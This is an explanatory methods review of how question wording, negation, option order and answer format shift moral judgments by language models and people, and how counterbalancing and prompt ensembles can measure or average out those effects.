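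Pooling the forms of the proposal can hide the effect of negation just as much. Across all 14 dilemmas, endorsement by the Chinese-origin models fell by 16 points between the first two forms and rose by 5 between the last two. The combined contrast was a 5.8-point fall, with a confidence interval that included zero. Someone who saw only that result could reasonably have concluded that negation made no difference to these models.

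### When the scoring creates the effect

The largest swings in this experiment came from four small models with publicly available weights. They endorsed the act in 24% of answers to "should", 77% of answers to "should not" and 100% of answers to the last form. The gap between the first two figures may reflect a tendency to disagree with any proposal, rather than a change of view about whether the repairman should rob. The models rejected "should" about 76% of the time and "should not" about 77% of the time, and the scoring counted each rejection of "should not" as an endorsement of the robbery.

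A judge who thinks the act is optional can coherently reject both statements. To check whether the models held this view, Elkins and Chun had two people read 198 of the answers, including the models' reasons, and label the stance each answer took. Only one answer treated the act as permissible but not required, so this view doesn't explain why the models rejected both statements.

The human labels showed that 39 (38%) of the 102 answers the binary score counted as endorsements did not endorse the act. In 25 of the 39, the model opposed the act, and in most of the rest it was uncertain or refused to judge. For example, a model might disagree with "he should not rob the store" and then explain why robbery is wrong. It had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before writing its reasons, so it may have misread the statement rather than changed its view of robbery. This error is still serious in a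 model that gives advice, but fixing it would require improving the model's reading rather than its moral judgment.

Human labels also change the direction of the result. Averaged over all 16 models, the binary score rises from about 28% for "should" to about 42% for "should not", but Elkins and Chun's estimate of genuine endorsement, based on the labelled answers, falls from 34% to 26%. The labelled sample is too small to settle which way the models moved, and its 34% for "should" is higher than the binary score, which ought to be an upper limit. Still, the labels give a good reason not to trust a large swing in forced-choice answers until somebody has read a sample of them.

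To compare models, Elkins and Chun use a Negation Sensitivity Index, which is the highest endorsement rate under any form of the proposal minus the lowest. A score of 0 means the endorsement rate is the same under every form, and 1 means the model always endorses the proposal under one form and never under another. GPT-5.1 scored 0.18, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71, and two of the small models scored 0.86. Elkins and Chun rank the models using all four forms, so the published index measures more than sensitivity to negation.

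The index also turns noise into apparent sensitivity, because the highest of four noisy rates will nearly always exceed the lowest. A model with a 50% chance of endorsing an act under every form would still score about 0.19 on one dilemma, given 30 answers per form. Elkins and Chun estimate this excess by simulation, and correcting for it lowers Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.18 to 0.07. The index also can't distinguish a model that endorses more acts after "not" from one that endorses fewer, because it has no sign. Elkins and Chun suggest a signed measure for polarity pairs, which adds the rates of agreement with "should" and "should not" and subtracts 1. The small models scored −0.54 on this measure because they often rejected both, and the Chinese-origin models scored +0.16 because they sometimes accepted both.

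### Changing how the model answers

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the answer procedure without changing the posts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system message, where developers put a chatbot's standing instructions, flipped 22.5%. Letting the model give free-form advice flipped 55.0%. They report 67.6% agreement overall between the structured procedures, though their figures for individual models are higher, at 71 to 78%.

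They conclude that procedure matters more than any change to the story. The comparison seems to overstate the effect of procedure, because the samples differ. The procedure tests used the sample balanced by type of verdict. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts are by far the most stable, so a sample with fewer of them will flip more often whatever the researcher changes. Some of the 55% for free-form replies also comes from errors in sorting the replies into verdicts. A model marked 40% of such replies as containing no verdict, while two people who checked its sorting marked 15 to 19%.

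The direction of the changes is more informative. Across all the procedure tests, 1,715 flips cleared a narrator whom the usual procedure had blamed, and only 395 did the reverse. Changes to the story had, on balance, shifted judgments towards blame. A single "sensitivity" score that combined procedure and story changes would hide this difference in direction.

Models that reason at length before answering still depend on such details. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models and found an overall flip rate of 19.4%. Comparisons between versions of one model best isolate the effect of reasoning, and they show small gains. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured procedures for 67.8% of posts without extended reasoning and 69.2% with it. For DeepSeek the figures were 58.6% and 61.3%. OpenAI's o3-mini was much more consistent than GPT-4.1 (78.4% against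 58.9%), but these are different models, so reasoning may not be the cause. When the models rechecked their reasoning under all three procedures, their verdicts agreed only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never rechecked it. This is probably because hard cases prompt rechecking, not because rechecking makes verdicts less consistent.

Elkins and Chun found a much larger difference between two versions of Grok 4.1, which scored 0.47 on their index without reasoning and 0.20 with it. My best guess from the two results is that reasoning helps a model parse "should not" much more than it helps the model decide close cases about who was in the wrong.

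### What separate groups can reveal

A researcher can show a model both wordings and count how often its judgment changes. In most framing experiments on people, each person sees only one wording, so the researcher can't observe whether that person's judgment would change. The approval rates in the two groups still put limits on how many people would have switched.

If p1 and p2 are the approval rates for the two versions, and a is the share of people who would approve under both, then the share who would switch is p1 + p2 − 2a. Since a can't be larger than the smaller of the two rates, at least |p1 − p2| would switch. It also can't be smaller than zero or p1 + p2 − 1, so the share who would switch is at most the smaller of p1 + p2 and 2 − p1 − p2. These bounds assume that the groups are alike, and they ignore sampling error.

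| Judgment | Rate in each group | Share who would switch |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the certain programme in the disease problem | 72%, 22% | 50–94% |
| Diverting the trolley is acceptable | 94%, 78% | 16–28% |
| Pushing the man off the footbridge is acceptable | 46%, 48% | 2–94% |
| Lying to a friend who is buying your car is worse than lying to a stranger | 88%, 66% | 22–46% |
| An act with a lucky outcome is as good or bad as the same act with an unlucky one | 62%, 66% | 4–72% |

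The group averages for the footbridge case can't rule out the unlikely possibility that 94% of people would give a different answer in the other order, even though the averages appear to show no order effect. Group averages tightly limit the share of people whose answers depend on order only when at least one of the groups is nearly unanimous.

These limits bear on a dispute among philosophers. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without further support. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that their reliability depends on how likely a person's verdict is to change with the frame. She took the gap between the two groups in each study as that probability. In the car example the gap is 22 points, so she gave a randomly chosen person a 78% chance of answering the same way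 in either order. Across the studies that found an effect, the average chance of answering the same way was 80%. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a 45% chance of error is too high to justify a belief, but she argued that 20% is not obviously too high.

The gap, though, is only the minimum share of people who could have switched. Her calculation is right only if nobody moves against the general trend. For the judgment about luck, the most stable in her survey, she gives a 96% chance of the same answer, but any figure from 28% to 96% is consistent with the data. Her assumption is also hard to reconcile with retest noise. If 10 to 20% of people reverse their verdict within a week for no apparent reason, some will also move each way between two framings, and those movements cancel in the group averages. So 80% is an upper bound, and the data don't show whether most people's intuitions survive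 reframing.

Two other features of her survey make its results less favourable to her case. Her average leaves out studies that found no effect, and many of the studies it includes used strange dilemmas on which people are unlikely to have firm views. But she also excluded the disease problem, which has one of the largest gaps, because it asks people to choose a programme rather than judge whether a choice is morally right.

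Demaree-Cotton raises two further difficulties herself. First, several framings may act at once in ordinary life, and if each left a judgment unchanged 80% of the time independently of the others, only 51% of judgments would stay the same under three. Nobody had tested whether framings combine this way. Second, if framing changes 20% of judgments on average, it could be that everyone is swayed a fifth of the time or that a fifth of people are swayed every time. We can only find out which by measuring the same people repeatedly.

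Andow accepts for the sake of argument that most verdicts survive changes in framing, but points out that a person can be consistently wrong. His main objection is that framing can change how strongly people hold a view without changing the view. Philosophers often weigh one intuition against another, so a weaker intuition can lead to a different theory. He cites order effects of 0.74 to 0.95 standard deviations on a six-point scale in four trolley cases. These figures support him less than they seem to, because the share of people on each side of the question also differed between orders by 28 to 40 percentage points, so the averages moved partly because verdicts changed. To isolate strength, a researcher would have to look at people who stayed on the same side. Each group also had only 25 people. Still, his general point is right and is a reason to collect ratings or probabilities along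 with verdicts.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparing separate groups can't by itself give an accurate estimate of how much framing affects moral judgments. They tested four types of framing effect on people who saw both versions, and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

People asked the same question twice may remember their first answer and repeat it. A delay helps, but it also gives them time to change their minds for other reasons. The best design I can see is to question everyone twice, a week apart, and randomly choose half of them to get the other wording the second time. If 15% of those who see the same wording change their verdict, and 30% of those who see a new wording do, the researcher can report both figures, along with how many people moved in each direction.

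## Counterbalancing and averaging over framings

The simplest remedy for a known presentation effect is counterbalancing, which means using every presentation equally often and averaging the answers. If a model favours whichever option comes first, putting each option first half the time makes the bias help both options equally. Counterbalancing suits features whose few possible values can all be listed, such as the order of two cases, but nobody can list every paraphrase of a question. It works well against some biases and does nothing about others, and researchers can't tell from the average alone which kind were present.

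### Covering every version

Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as simple as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that biases in how researchers had presented the options confounded earlier results.

Full counterbalancing uses every combination of the features. In the floodgate case, the two options can come in either order and carry either letter, the question can ask whether the model approves or opposes, and the text can count the homes that stay dry or the homes that flood, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions. Using all 16 shows whether features interact, for example if a model favours the first option only when the text counts flooded homes. A language model can answer each version in a separate conversation, so that no version influences another.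 With people, a researcher usually has to spread the versions across participants.

The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of items. Three items can be ordered in six ways, four in 24, and six in 720. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* (Leloup, Meert and Samson, 2018) describes a mock trial that used all six orders of three testimonies. Judges convicted less often when the independent eyewitness came last.

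A Latin square needs only as many orders as there are cases, and puts each case in each position once. The obvious way to build one is to keep moving the first case to the end: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC. This balances position, but B comes directly after A in three of the four orders, so any influence of A on B remains in the results. A better square for four cases is:

| Group of participants | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
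|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Here each case also comes directly after every other case exactly once. An odd number of cases usually takes two squares.

Balanced keying is a form of counterbalancing for questionnaires. Half the statements express the attitude in question ("People should give to strangers in need") and half express its opposite, and the researcher reverses the scores on the second half. Suppose someone's real position is 4 on a seven-point scale, but she agrees with everything one point too strongly, so she answers 5 to every statement. The reversed statements then score 8 − 5 = 3, and her average is 4, her real position. With seven statements expressing the attitude and three expressing its opposite, she would score 4.4.

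Averaging answers to a statement and its reverse doesn't fully cancel a bias toward agreeing at the ends of the scale. Someone whose real position is 7 on a 7-point scale can't agree any more strongly, so her bias affects only the reversed statements, where she answers 2 instead of 1. Reverse-scoring turns that 2 into a 6, and her average is 6.5 instead of 7. The method also requires the statements to be opposites, and "should" and "should not" statements often aren't.

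### What cancels

Percentages are also bounded at 0 and 100, so the derivation works better in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has about 1.39 and 20% has about −1.39.

Suppose a judge would choose option A with log-odds m if position had no influence, and coming first adds b to an option's log-odds. When A comes first, its log-odds are m + b. When A comes second, the other option gets the benefit, so A's log-odds are m − b. Then:

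- the average is ((m + b) + (m − b)) / 2 = m
- half the difference is ((m + b) − (m − b)) / 2 = b

Averaging therefore recovers the judgment, and the difference gives the size of the bias.

If a model chooses A 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. Their average is 0.49, which converts back to 62%, while averaging the raw percentages gives 60%. The two methods differ more when one of the percentages is near 0% or 100%, because the same shift in log-odds changes a probability less near those extremes. For example, if the model's underlying preference for A is m = 3 in log-odds and the order shifts it up or down by b = 2, the percentages are 99.3% and 73.1%. Averaging them directly gives 86%, while averaging the log-odds gives 95%.

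Which figure to use depends on what the researcher wants to know. If half of a model's users list A first, they will get A exactly 60% of the time. The 62% figure estimates how often the model would choose A if position had no effect, and it is right only if position adds the same amount to whichever option comes first. The researcher can't test this assumption with only two percentages, because some m and b will always fit them.

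*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) collected 1.35 million answers to 20 moral dilemmas from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations. It first used rating questions to place each model's view of each dilemma on a continuous scale. When a model had a clear view, it gave nearly the same verdict under opposite forms of a yes-or-no question, but when it was close to undecided, its verdicts differed widely between the two forms. A constant shift in log-odds would produce this pattern.

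If a model chooses A in 30 answers out of 30, the log-odds are infinite. A common fix is to add half an answer to each count, which turns 30 and 0 into 30.5 and 0.5, or 98.4% for A. Using the model's token probabilities is better where the developer makes them available.

### Why a yes-or-no question needs several reversals

A model asked "Do you approve of opening the gate? Yes or no" could favour "yes" because of the word itself, because it is listed first, or because it affirms what the question asks. Also asking "Do you oppose opening the gate?" changes all three at once, because a model that supports opening the gate must now answer "no". Huang therefore also swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", which separates a preference for the word from a preference for its position.

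Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had the largest gap. With "yes" printed first, it supported the same course of action 91 percentage points less often when support took a "yes" than when it took a "no". A pull towards the word "no" accounts for 70 of those points and a pull towards the last option for the other 21. (Huang could decode fewer of this model's answers than he had planned, so the figures are less certain than most of the others.)

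Averaging over the two questions cancels this bias but leaves little signal. A model that says "no" to everything supports the gate 0% of the time on one question and 100% on the other, so it averages 50% on every dilemma. With a gap of 91 points between the two questions, the raw average can't be more than 4.5 points from 50%, however firm the model's underlying view. Converting to log-odds can widen that range, but it also amplifies the noise.

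GPT-5.6-Luna with no reasoning had the opposite problem. Its gap on the yes-or-no questions was only 8 points, which could be due to chance. But when Huang replaced the answer words with the letters A and B, and varied which letter meant what and which answer came first, the model supported a course of action 42 points more often when doing so meant affirming the question. Huang calls this "verdict attachment", and it also appeared with other pairs of labels.

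A researcher who balanced the letters and positions but always asked "Do you approve?" would leave verdict attachment in the result. If the model were evenly split on a dilemma, a bias of this size would make the average about 71% instead of 50%. Asking "Do you oppose?" equally often removes the bias from the average. The reason the gap was so small in the yes-or-no format is less clear. A pull towards the word "no" may have offset the pull towards affirming, or the letters may have changed how the model answered.

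Some evidence suggests that balanced averages capture a real judgment. Huang also let models state a decision in their own words, then had a separate model record which course they chose. In the typical configuration, these decisions correlated at 0.87 with the balanced yes-or-no results across the dilemmas. But a correlation wouldn't reveal a bias that shifted the results for every dilemma by the same amount.

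### A bias that every version shares

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, studied two biases, only one of which is cancelled by reversing the question. Dolan (2025) describes their four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 people from a representative US sample judged 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. The second, with 474 new people, tested whether answers agreed across equivalent wordings of the dilemmas. The third used everyday dilemmas adapted from the same Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used.

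In the Reddit dilemmas, Cheung and colleagues asked both about doing something and about not doing it, and the models tended to answer "no" either way. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the average difference between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

Dolan reports that in the moral dilemmas the models also endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. On the questions about helping others, 404 Media reports that the models chose to help about half the time when helping required them to act, but 99.25% of the time on average when it only required carrying on as before, such as staying in a job you hate that helps many people. People chose to help about half the time in both situations.

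An example from 404 Media shows why rewording cancels only one of these biases. In it, you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Let m be a judge's log-odds of helping without either bias, n the bias towards the word "no", and o the bias towards inaction.

| Question | Answer that means helping | Log-odds of helping |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you leave the call to help?" | Yes | m − o − n |
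| "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" | No | m − o + n |

The average is m − o. The pull towards "no" cancels because it works against helping in one question and for it in the other. The pull towards inaction, o, remains because staying on the call is the inaction in both questions, however they are worded.

Cancelling o requires a different scenario. Suppose you are already talking to your roommate and the call is about to start. Helping now means continuing the conversation, so the log-odds are m + o − n and m + o + n, and averaging over all four versions gives m. However, the new scenario changes what the person does as well as how the question describes it, so the average makes sense only if the difference between acting and not acting is a nuisance feature.

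The method of averaging would also matter a lot here. If we take the models' figures as 50% and 99.25%, the raw average is about 75%, while averaging the log-odds gives 92%. If the higher figure were 98%, the raw average would hardly change, but the log-odds average would fall to 87.5%. Small errors near 100% have a large effect on log-odds, so a researcher should report both averages when a figure is that extreme.

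In their final study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained only to predict text, one trained further as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, trained further on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot showed strong versions of both biases and the other two didn't. This suggests that chatbot training introduced the biases, though the evidence comes from one family of models and doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

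Newer models aren't all biased in the same direction, so a researcher can't correct for the bias by subtracting the same amount from every model's score. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 5 was biased towards the word "yes".

### Pushes of unequal size

Averaging over both orders cancels position bias because the bias favors each option once. Gain and loss wordings lack this symmetry. Suppose that telling a judge how many homes will stay dry raises the log-odds of opening the gate by 0.3, and telling it how many will flood lowers them by 1.1. The average log-odds will then be 0.4 too low.

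The disease problem has the same difficulty. In the two versions, 72% and 22% of people chose the certain programme, which averages to 47% if the two descriptions get equal weight. A researcher could reasonably add a third version that states both how many people live and how many die, and the average would probably change even though nobody's judgment had changed. Counterbalancing the order of two options doesn't require choosing which versions to include, because there are only two possible orders.

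A bias can also be stronger in some cases than in others. This does little harm if the judge sees every case in both orders, because the bias cancels within each case, but it is a problem when each case appears only once. Suppose coming first adds 10 points to an option's lead over the other in 50 dilemmas and 2 points in another 50. If option A comes first in the 50 with the larger bias and second in the rest, its average lead over option B will be 4 points too high. Assigning the orders at random makes a large error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

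Leloup and colleagues had 37 students read 64 short stories about possible accidents and attempts to cause harm, and decide how much to punish the person responsible on a scale from 0 to 6. Each student read what the person intended before reading what happened in half of the stories, and afterwards in the other half. The researchers rotated the versions across students, so each student judged every story once, but different students saw different versions of it.

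The order effect was small and varied with the type of story. When nobody was hurt, students gave an average punishment of 1.69 if the outcome came last and 1.86 if it came first. When somebody was hurt, the order effect was not statistically significant. If the harmless stories had all used one order and the harmful ones the other, some of the order effect would have looked like an effect of the outcome.

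Clear-cut dilemmas can hide a bias completely. Two of Huang's configurations had gaps near zero. GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, where a bias could easily have changed its answers, so its small gap is good evidence that wording hardly affected it. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three. In Huang's model of its answers, it appears to have two large biases, one towards the word "no" and the other towards the first option. It might have shown a much larger gap on a harder set of dilemmas.

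### Carry-over that runs one way

When people judge several cases in a row, counterbalancing gives a fair comparison between the cases only if they influence each other equally. The trolley cases influence each other unequally. In Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello's experiment, judging the footbridge case first lowered acceptance of diverting the trolley from 94% to 78%, while acceptance of pushing the man was 46% when that case came first and 48% when it came second.

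Averaging over the orders gives 86% for diverting and 47% for pushing, a difference of 39 points. Among people who had read nothing else, the figures were 94% and 46%, a difference of 48 points. The balanced design therefore reduces the difference by 9 points.

More generally, if approval of diverting falls by c after the other case and approval of pushing rises by d, the averages understate the difference by (c + d)/2, which here is (16 + 2)/2 = 9 points. If approval of pushing had also fallen by 16 points, both averages would have been 8 points too low and the difference between them would have been correct.

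*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012), the published version of the article by Wiegmann and colleagues, argues that this pattern is general. An act loses approval only if people normally accept it and the case directly before it involves an act they reject. If only the directly preceding case matters, the Latin square in the table above is a sensible design, because each case follows each of the others equally often. But it spreads the carry-over evenly and doesn't remove it, so the acceptable acts would still lose approval and the unacceptable ones would not.

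Leloup and colleagues describe one explanation, from Wiegmann and Waldmann, that an unambiguous case can change how people see an ambiguous one but not the other way round. The switch case is ambiguous because a reader can imagine that the trolley stops before it reaches the person on the side track, while the footbridge case offers no way to save the five without killing the man. Leloup and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when people judged both how wrong an act was and how much punishment it deserved. The order of the questions affected the punishment ratings but not the wrongness ratings, probably because it is less obvious what people should consider when they rate punishment.

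*Sacrificing objects instead of persons* discusses order effects that run in both directions and calls them a puzzle. Researchers therefore can't confidently predict the direction of carry-over, and should report the results for each order.

One solution is to use only the first answer from each person. With two cases this throws away half the data, and it measures what people think of a case in isolation, which may differ from what they would think after considering similar ones. Researchers also have to choose which similar cases to show. Andow describes a trolley case in which the side track loops back towards the five people, so that a bystander's body has to stop the trolley. More people accept diverting it after reading the ordinary switch case than after reading about a bystander being pushed into its path. An average over those two orders therefore depends on which earlier cases the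 researcher chose.

### Keeping the orders apart

*Do large language models rank moral values?* treats disagreement between presentation orders as a finding in its own right. Five models chose the morally worse of two acts, each violating one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. The researchers used all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and kept the data from the two orders separate, which gave 12 datasets per model and 60 in total.

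For each set, they tested whether a single ranking could describe the model's choices. For example, if a model treats cruelty as worse than cheating and cheating as worse than disloyalty, it should also treat cruelty as worse than disloyalty. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed a lenient test, which required only that the model choose the higher-ranked violation at least half the time.

In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, the two orders produced different rankings or different violations of the ranking rule. This measure counts even a swap between two neighbouring principles as a difference, but some changes were much larger. In one of Grok's sets, reversing the order moved violations of physical care from the worst of the seven to the second-least bad. Retest noise can't explain these changes, because the researchers read the models' probabilities directly instead of sampling answers.

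They then averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five models now passed the lenient test, and all four ranked physical care violations as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the 12 sets. The average also combined different acts at different levels of severity, so order alone doesn't explain the mismatch.

Averaging over two orders can also destroy a ranking. The researchers give an example with three options, x, y and z:

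| | Prefers x to y | Prefers y to z | Prefers x to z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set | 90% | 60% | 90% | x, y, z |
| Another set | 20% | 90% | 0% | y, z, x |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% | None |

Each set has a clear ranking, but the averages put x above y, y above z, and z above x. If the two sets came from asking the same questions in different orders, averaging would make a judge with two coherent but conflicting rankings look incoherent.

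### Averages and individual judgments

Counterbalancing can give an unbiased estimate of how a population would answer if everyone were equally likely to see each version, but it doesn't remove the effect of presentation from any individual's judgment. A person who rejected diverting the trolley because the footbridge case came first still rejects it after the researcher computes the average. If a model approves of opening the floodgate 80% of the time when that option comes first and 40% when it comes second, the researcher can report an average of 60%, but each town council that consults the model will still get an answer that depends on how it listed the options.

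Very different models can also have the same average. One model might be evenly split on the floodgate in both orders, while another always chooses the first option. Both average 50%, but order determines only the second model's verdict. Researchers should therefore report the difference between orders next to the average.

A developer can also put both orders to the model whenever a user asks a question and combine the two results, so that the answer no longer depends on the order in which the user wrote the options. With 80% and 40%, the combined answer would favour opening the gate. But if the model always chooses whichever option comes first, the combined result is a tie, and the developer has to decide whether the software should pick an answer or tell the user that the model has no stable view.

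## Combining answers from many prompts

Nobody can list every way of asking whether a council should open a floodgate, so a researcher who wants to average over wordings has to use a sample. A prompt ensemble is a set of prompts that word the same question differently, used together so that the researcher can combine the answers. The researcher generates paraphrases, checks that they keep the meaning, gives each to the model several times, combines the answers and reports how much they vary.

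### The MoralChoice survey

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gave later researchers a template for combining answers from many prompts. Its survey, MoralChoice, put 1,367 scenarios to 28 language models. In 687 of the scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian rather than speeding up. In the other 680, neither action is clearly better, as when a terminally ill mother asks her child to help her die.

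Each scenario came in six question forms. Three templates (A/B, Repeat and Compare) had the model pick a letter, repeat the action it preferred or compare the two actions, and each template listed the actions in both orders, which cancels position bias. The models gave ten answers per form on the ambiguous scenarios and five on the clear ones. Scherrer and colleagues then calculated what they call the marginal action likelihood:

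p(action) = sum over forms of p(action | form) × weight(form)

They gave all six forms equal weight, so this is a plain average.

They also used entropy to measure consistency and uncertainty separately. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0, an 80–20 split has 0.72 and an even split has 1. QF-E, the average entropy within each form, measures how unsure the model is when the wording is fixed. QF-C, or question-form consistency, is 1 minus the average divergence of each form's answers from the overall average, so it equals 1 when every form produces the same probabilities.

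It follows from these definitions that the entropy of the overall average equals QF-E plus (1 − QF-C). An average of 50% always has an entropy of 1, but that can come from indecision, from wording or from both:

| Approval under half the forms | Approval under the other half | Average | QF-E | QF-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 85% | 15% | 50% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
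| 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the top row the cause is indecision alone, and in the bottom row it is wording alone.

The separate measures helped explain why several of the smallest models looked unsure of the obviously better action in the clear scenarios. Of these models, three from OpenAI were confident under each question form but gave different answers to different forms, while those from Google and BigScience were consistently unsure.

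Scherrer and colleagues chose rather generous cut-offs, though. They count a model as certain if its QF-E is below 0.7 and as consistent if its QF-C is above 0.6. A model that matched the third row on every scenario would pass both tests, even though its usual verdict reverses between forms. It is safer to also publish the approval rate for each form.

### What newer models do

In 2023, most models were close to evenly split on the ambiguous scenarios, though a few large ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, averaged about 80–20. Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 mostly newer models on a subset of those scenarios, using the same six forms. Nineteen of the models leaned towards keeping the moral rule at stake, and newer releases from most companies did so more firmly than older ones.

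This firmness may not carry over to other ways of asking. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) tested models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families. The models had very similar preferences when they had to choose among six options, each representing a different moral value. But their preferences changed when they were given fewer options or asked whether they agreed with a single one.

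Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, shows how much a single prompt can mislead. An earlier study had found that OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, favoured sacrificing one person to save five much more often than GPT-4o, which doesn't. Its prompt on the trolley case began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" Himmelreich put four versions of this prompt to each of four OpenAI models, 100 times each. GPT-4o answered yes:

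- 14% of the time to the original prompt
- 14% when "Yes or No" became "No or Yes"
- 100% when the prompt described the case instead of naming it
- 99% when it asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible

On the last two versions, all four models answered yes at least 94% of the time, so the apparent difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models disappeared. GPT-4o's low rate of yes answers on the original prompt was mostly due to the 69% of replies in which it refused or gave no clear answer.

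Averaging GPT-4o's four figures gives 57%, which is far from its figure for any single prompt. If the researcher leaves out replies without a clear answer, as MoralChoice does, the average rises to about 74%. Researchers who combine prompts should therefore decide how to treat such replies before seeing the results.

### Writing and checking the prompts

The trolley prompts also show how easily a paraphrase can become a different question. In the footbridge case, GPT-4o-mini said yes 92% of the time when asked whether pushing the man was permissible, and at most 7% of the time when asked "Should I push?" Himmelreich treats the versions as attempts to measure one disposition, but "should" and "permissible" prompts arguably belong in separate ensembles, because an act can be permissible without being required.

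Software can catch some bad paraphrases. Sauter and Schirmer rewrote many of the original MoralChoice scenarios and compared each new text with the old one using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The average similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.27 for randomly matched texts. This shows that the rewritten scenarios stayed on topic, but their moral meaning could still have changed.

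*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) deliberately made small wording changes that alter a scenario's meaning. One changed "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" to "to shave him". Another described a person who pays off debts before "buying food for their children" instead of before "buying things for themselves". After the second change, people's average moral rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.70 to 3.81. A model that misses the difference when it judges the act may well miss it when it checks a paraphrase, so people should check at least a sample of the paraphrases.

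In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), a study of factual multiple-choice tests, annotators compared 20 randomly chosen paraphrases per language with the originals. A sample of this size can expose a bad paraphrase generator, but it is too small to confirm that a generator is good. Even if all 20 paraphrases pass, up to about 14% of the full set could be faulty (at 95% confidence).

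Researchers should give the model every case in every wording. Oh and Demberg re-examined a study of whom a self-driving car should spare, in which some kinds of victim appeared more often under one of the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" than under the other. A model that just tended to choose one label could therefore seem to value some people more than others. When they balanced the data, some models no longer showed a significant preference on several victim traits.

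It is also best to run all the prompts in the same period and in mixed order. Himmelreich sent the original trolley prompt to the same version of GPT-4o on two dates nine days apart, and the share of yes answers fell from 30% to 14%. If he had used one wording on each date, he could have mistaken this drift for an effect of wording.

### Votes, means and weights

The simplest method is a majority vote. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that, as the number of sampled answers grows, the vote almost certainly selects the model's most likely answer. If that answer is wrong, adding more votes makes the wrong result more likely. On a moral question with no answer key, voting exaggerates a slight tendency. If 55% of a model's answers approve of opening the gate, a majority of 101 independent answers would approve about 84% of the time.

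Averaging the probabilities preserves the margin. A researcher can also average the log-odds, or multiply the probabilities for each verdict and rescale them to add up to 100%. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes the difference between the main options: averaging reduces variance, while multiplying concentrates probability on answers that the prompts agree on. With three prompts, the methods can disagree about the verdict:

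| Method | Prompts give 55%, 55%, 5% | Prompts give 80%, 80%, 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Approve | Approve |
| Mean probability | 38% | 80% |
| Mean log-odds | 30% | 80% |
| Product | 7% | 98% |

The product treats each prompt as independent evidence. This makes little sense when one model answers all of them, since asking it three times doesn't give it three times as much reason to open the gate. For most purposes the mean probability is the better default, because it is easy to interpret as how often the model approves when one of the prompts is chosen at random.

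Another approach gives more accurate prompts more weight. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the best weights for voters whose errors are independent. A voter that is right with probability p gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), so one that is right 90% of the time outvotes five that are right 60% of the time. Using the formula requires knowing how often each voter is right, and in a moral dilemma nobody can work that out without first deciding the dilemma.

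*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) estimates reliability from the answers alone, without an answer key. This is risky for moral questions because a method that uses only the answers can't distinguish a sound judgment from a bias that most prompts share. *SaGE* (2024), an early study of whether models answer similar moral questions alike, found that consistency and accuracy were not directly related.

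*A Jury, Not an Electorate* also points out that a weighted vote can only return an answer that some voter gave. If every prompt asks whether to open the gate or leave it shut, no weighting will produce the suggestion to warn the smaller district and open the gate an hour later.

### Why more prompts help less than expected

Let s be the typical distance, in percentage points, between one prompt's approval rate and the average over all suitable wordings, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two prompts. The average of K prompts then has a variance of

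s²(1 + (K − 1)r)/K

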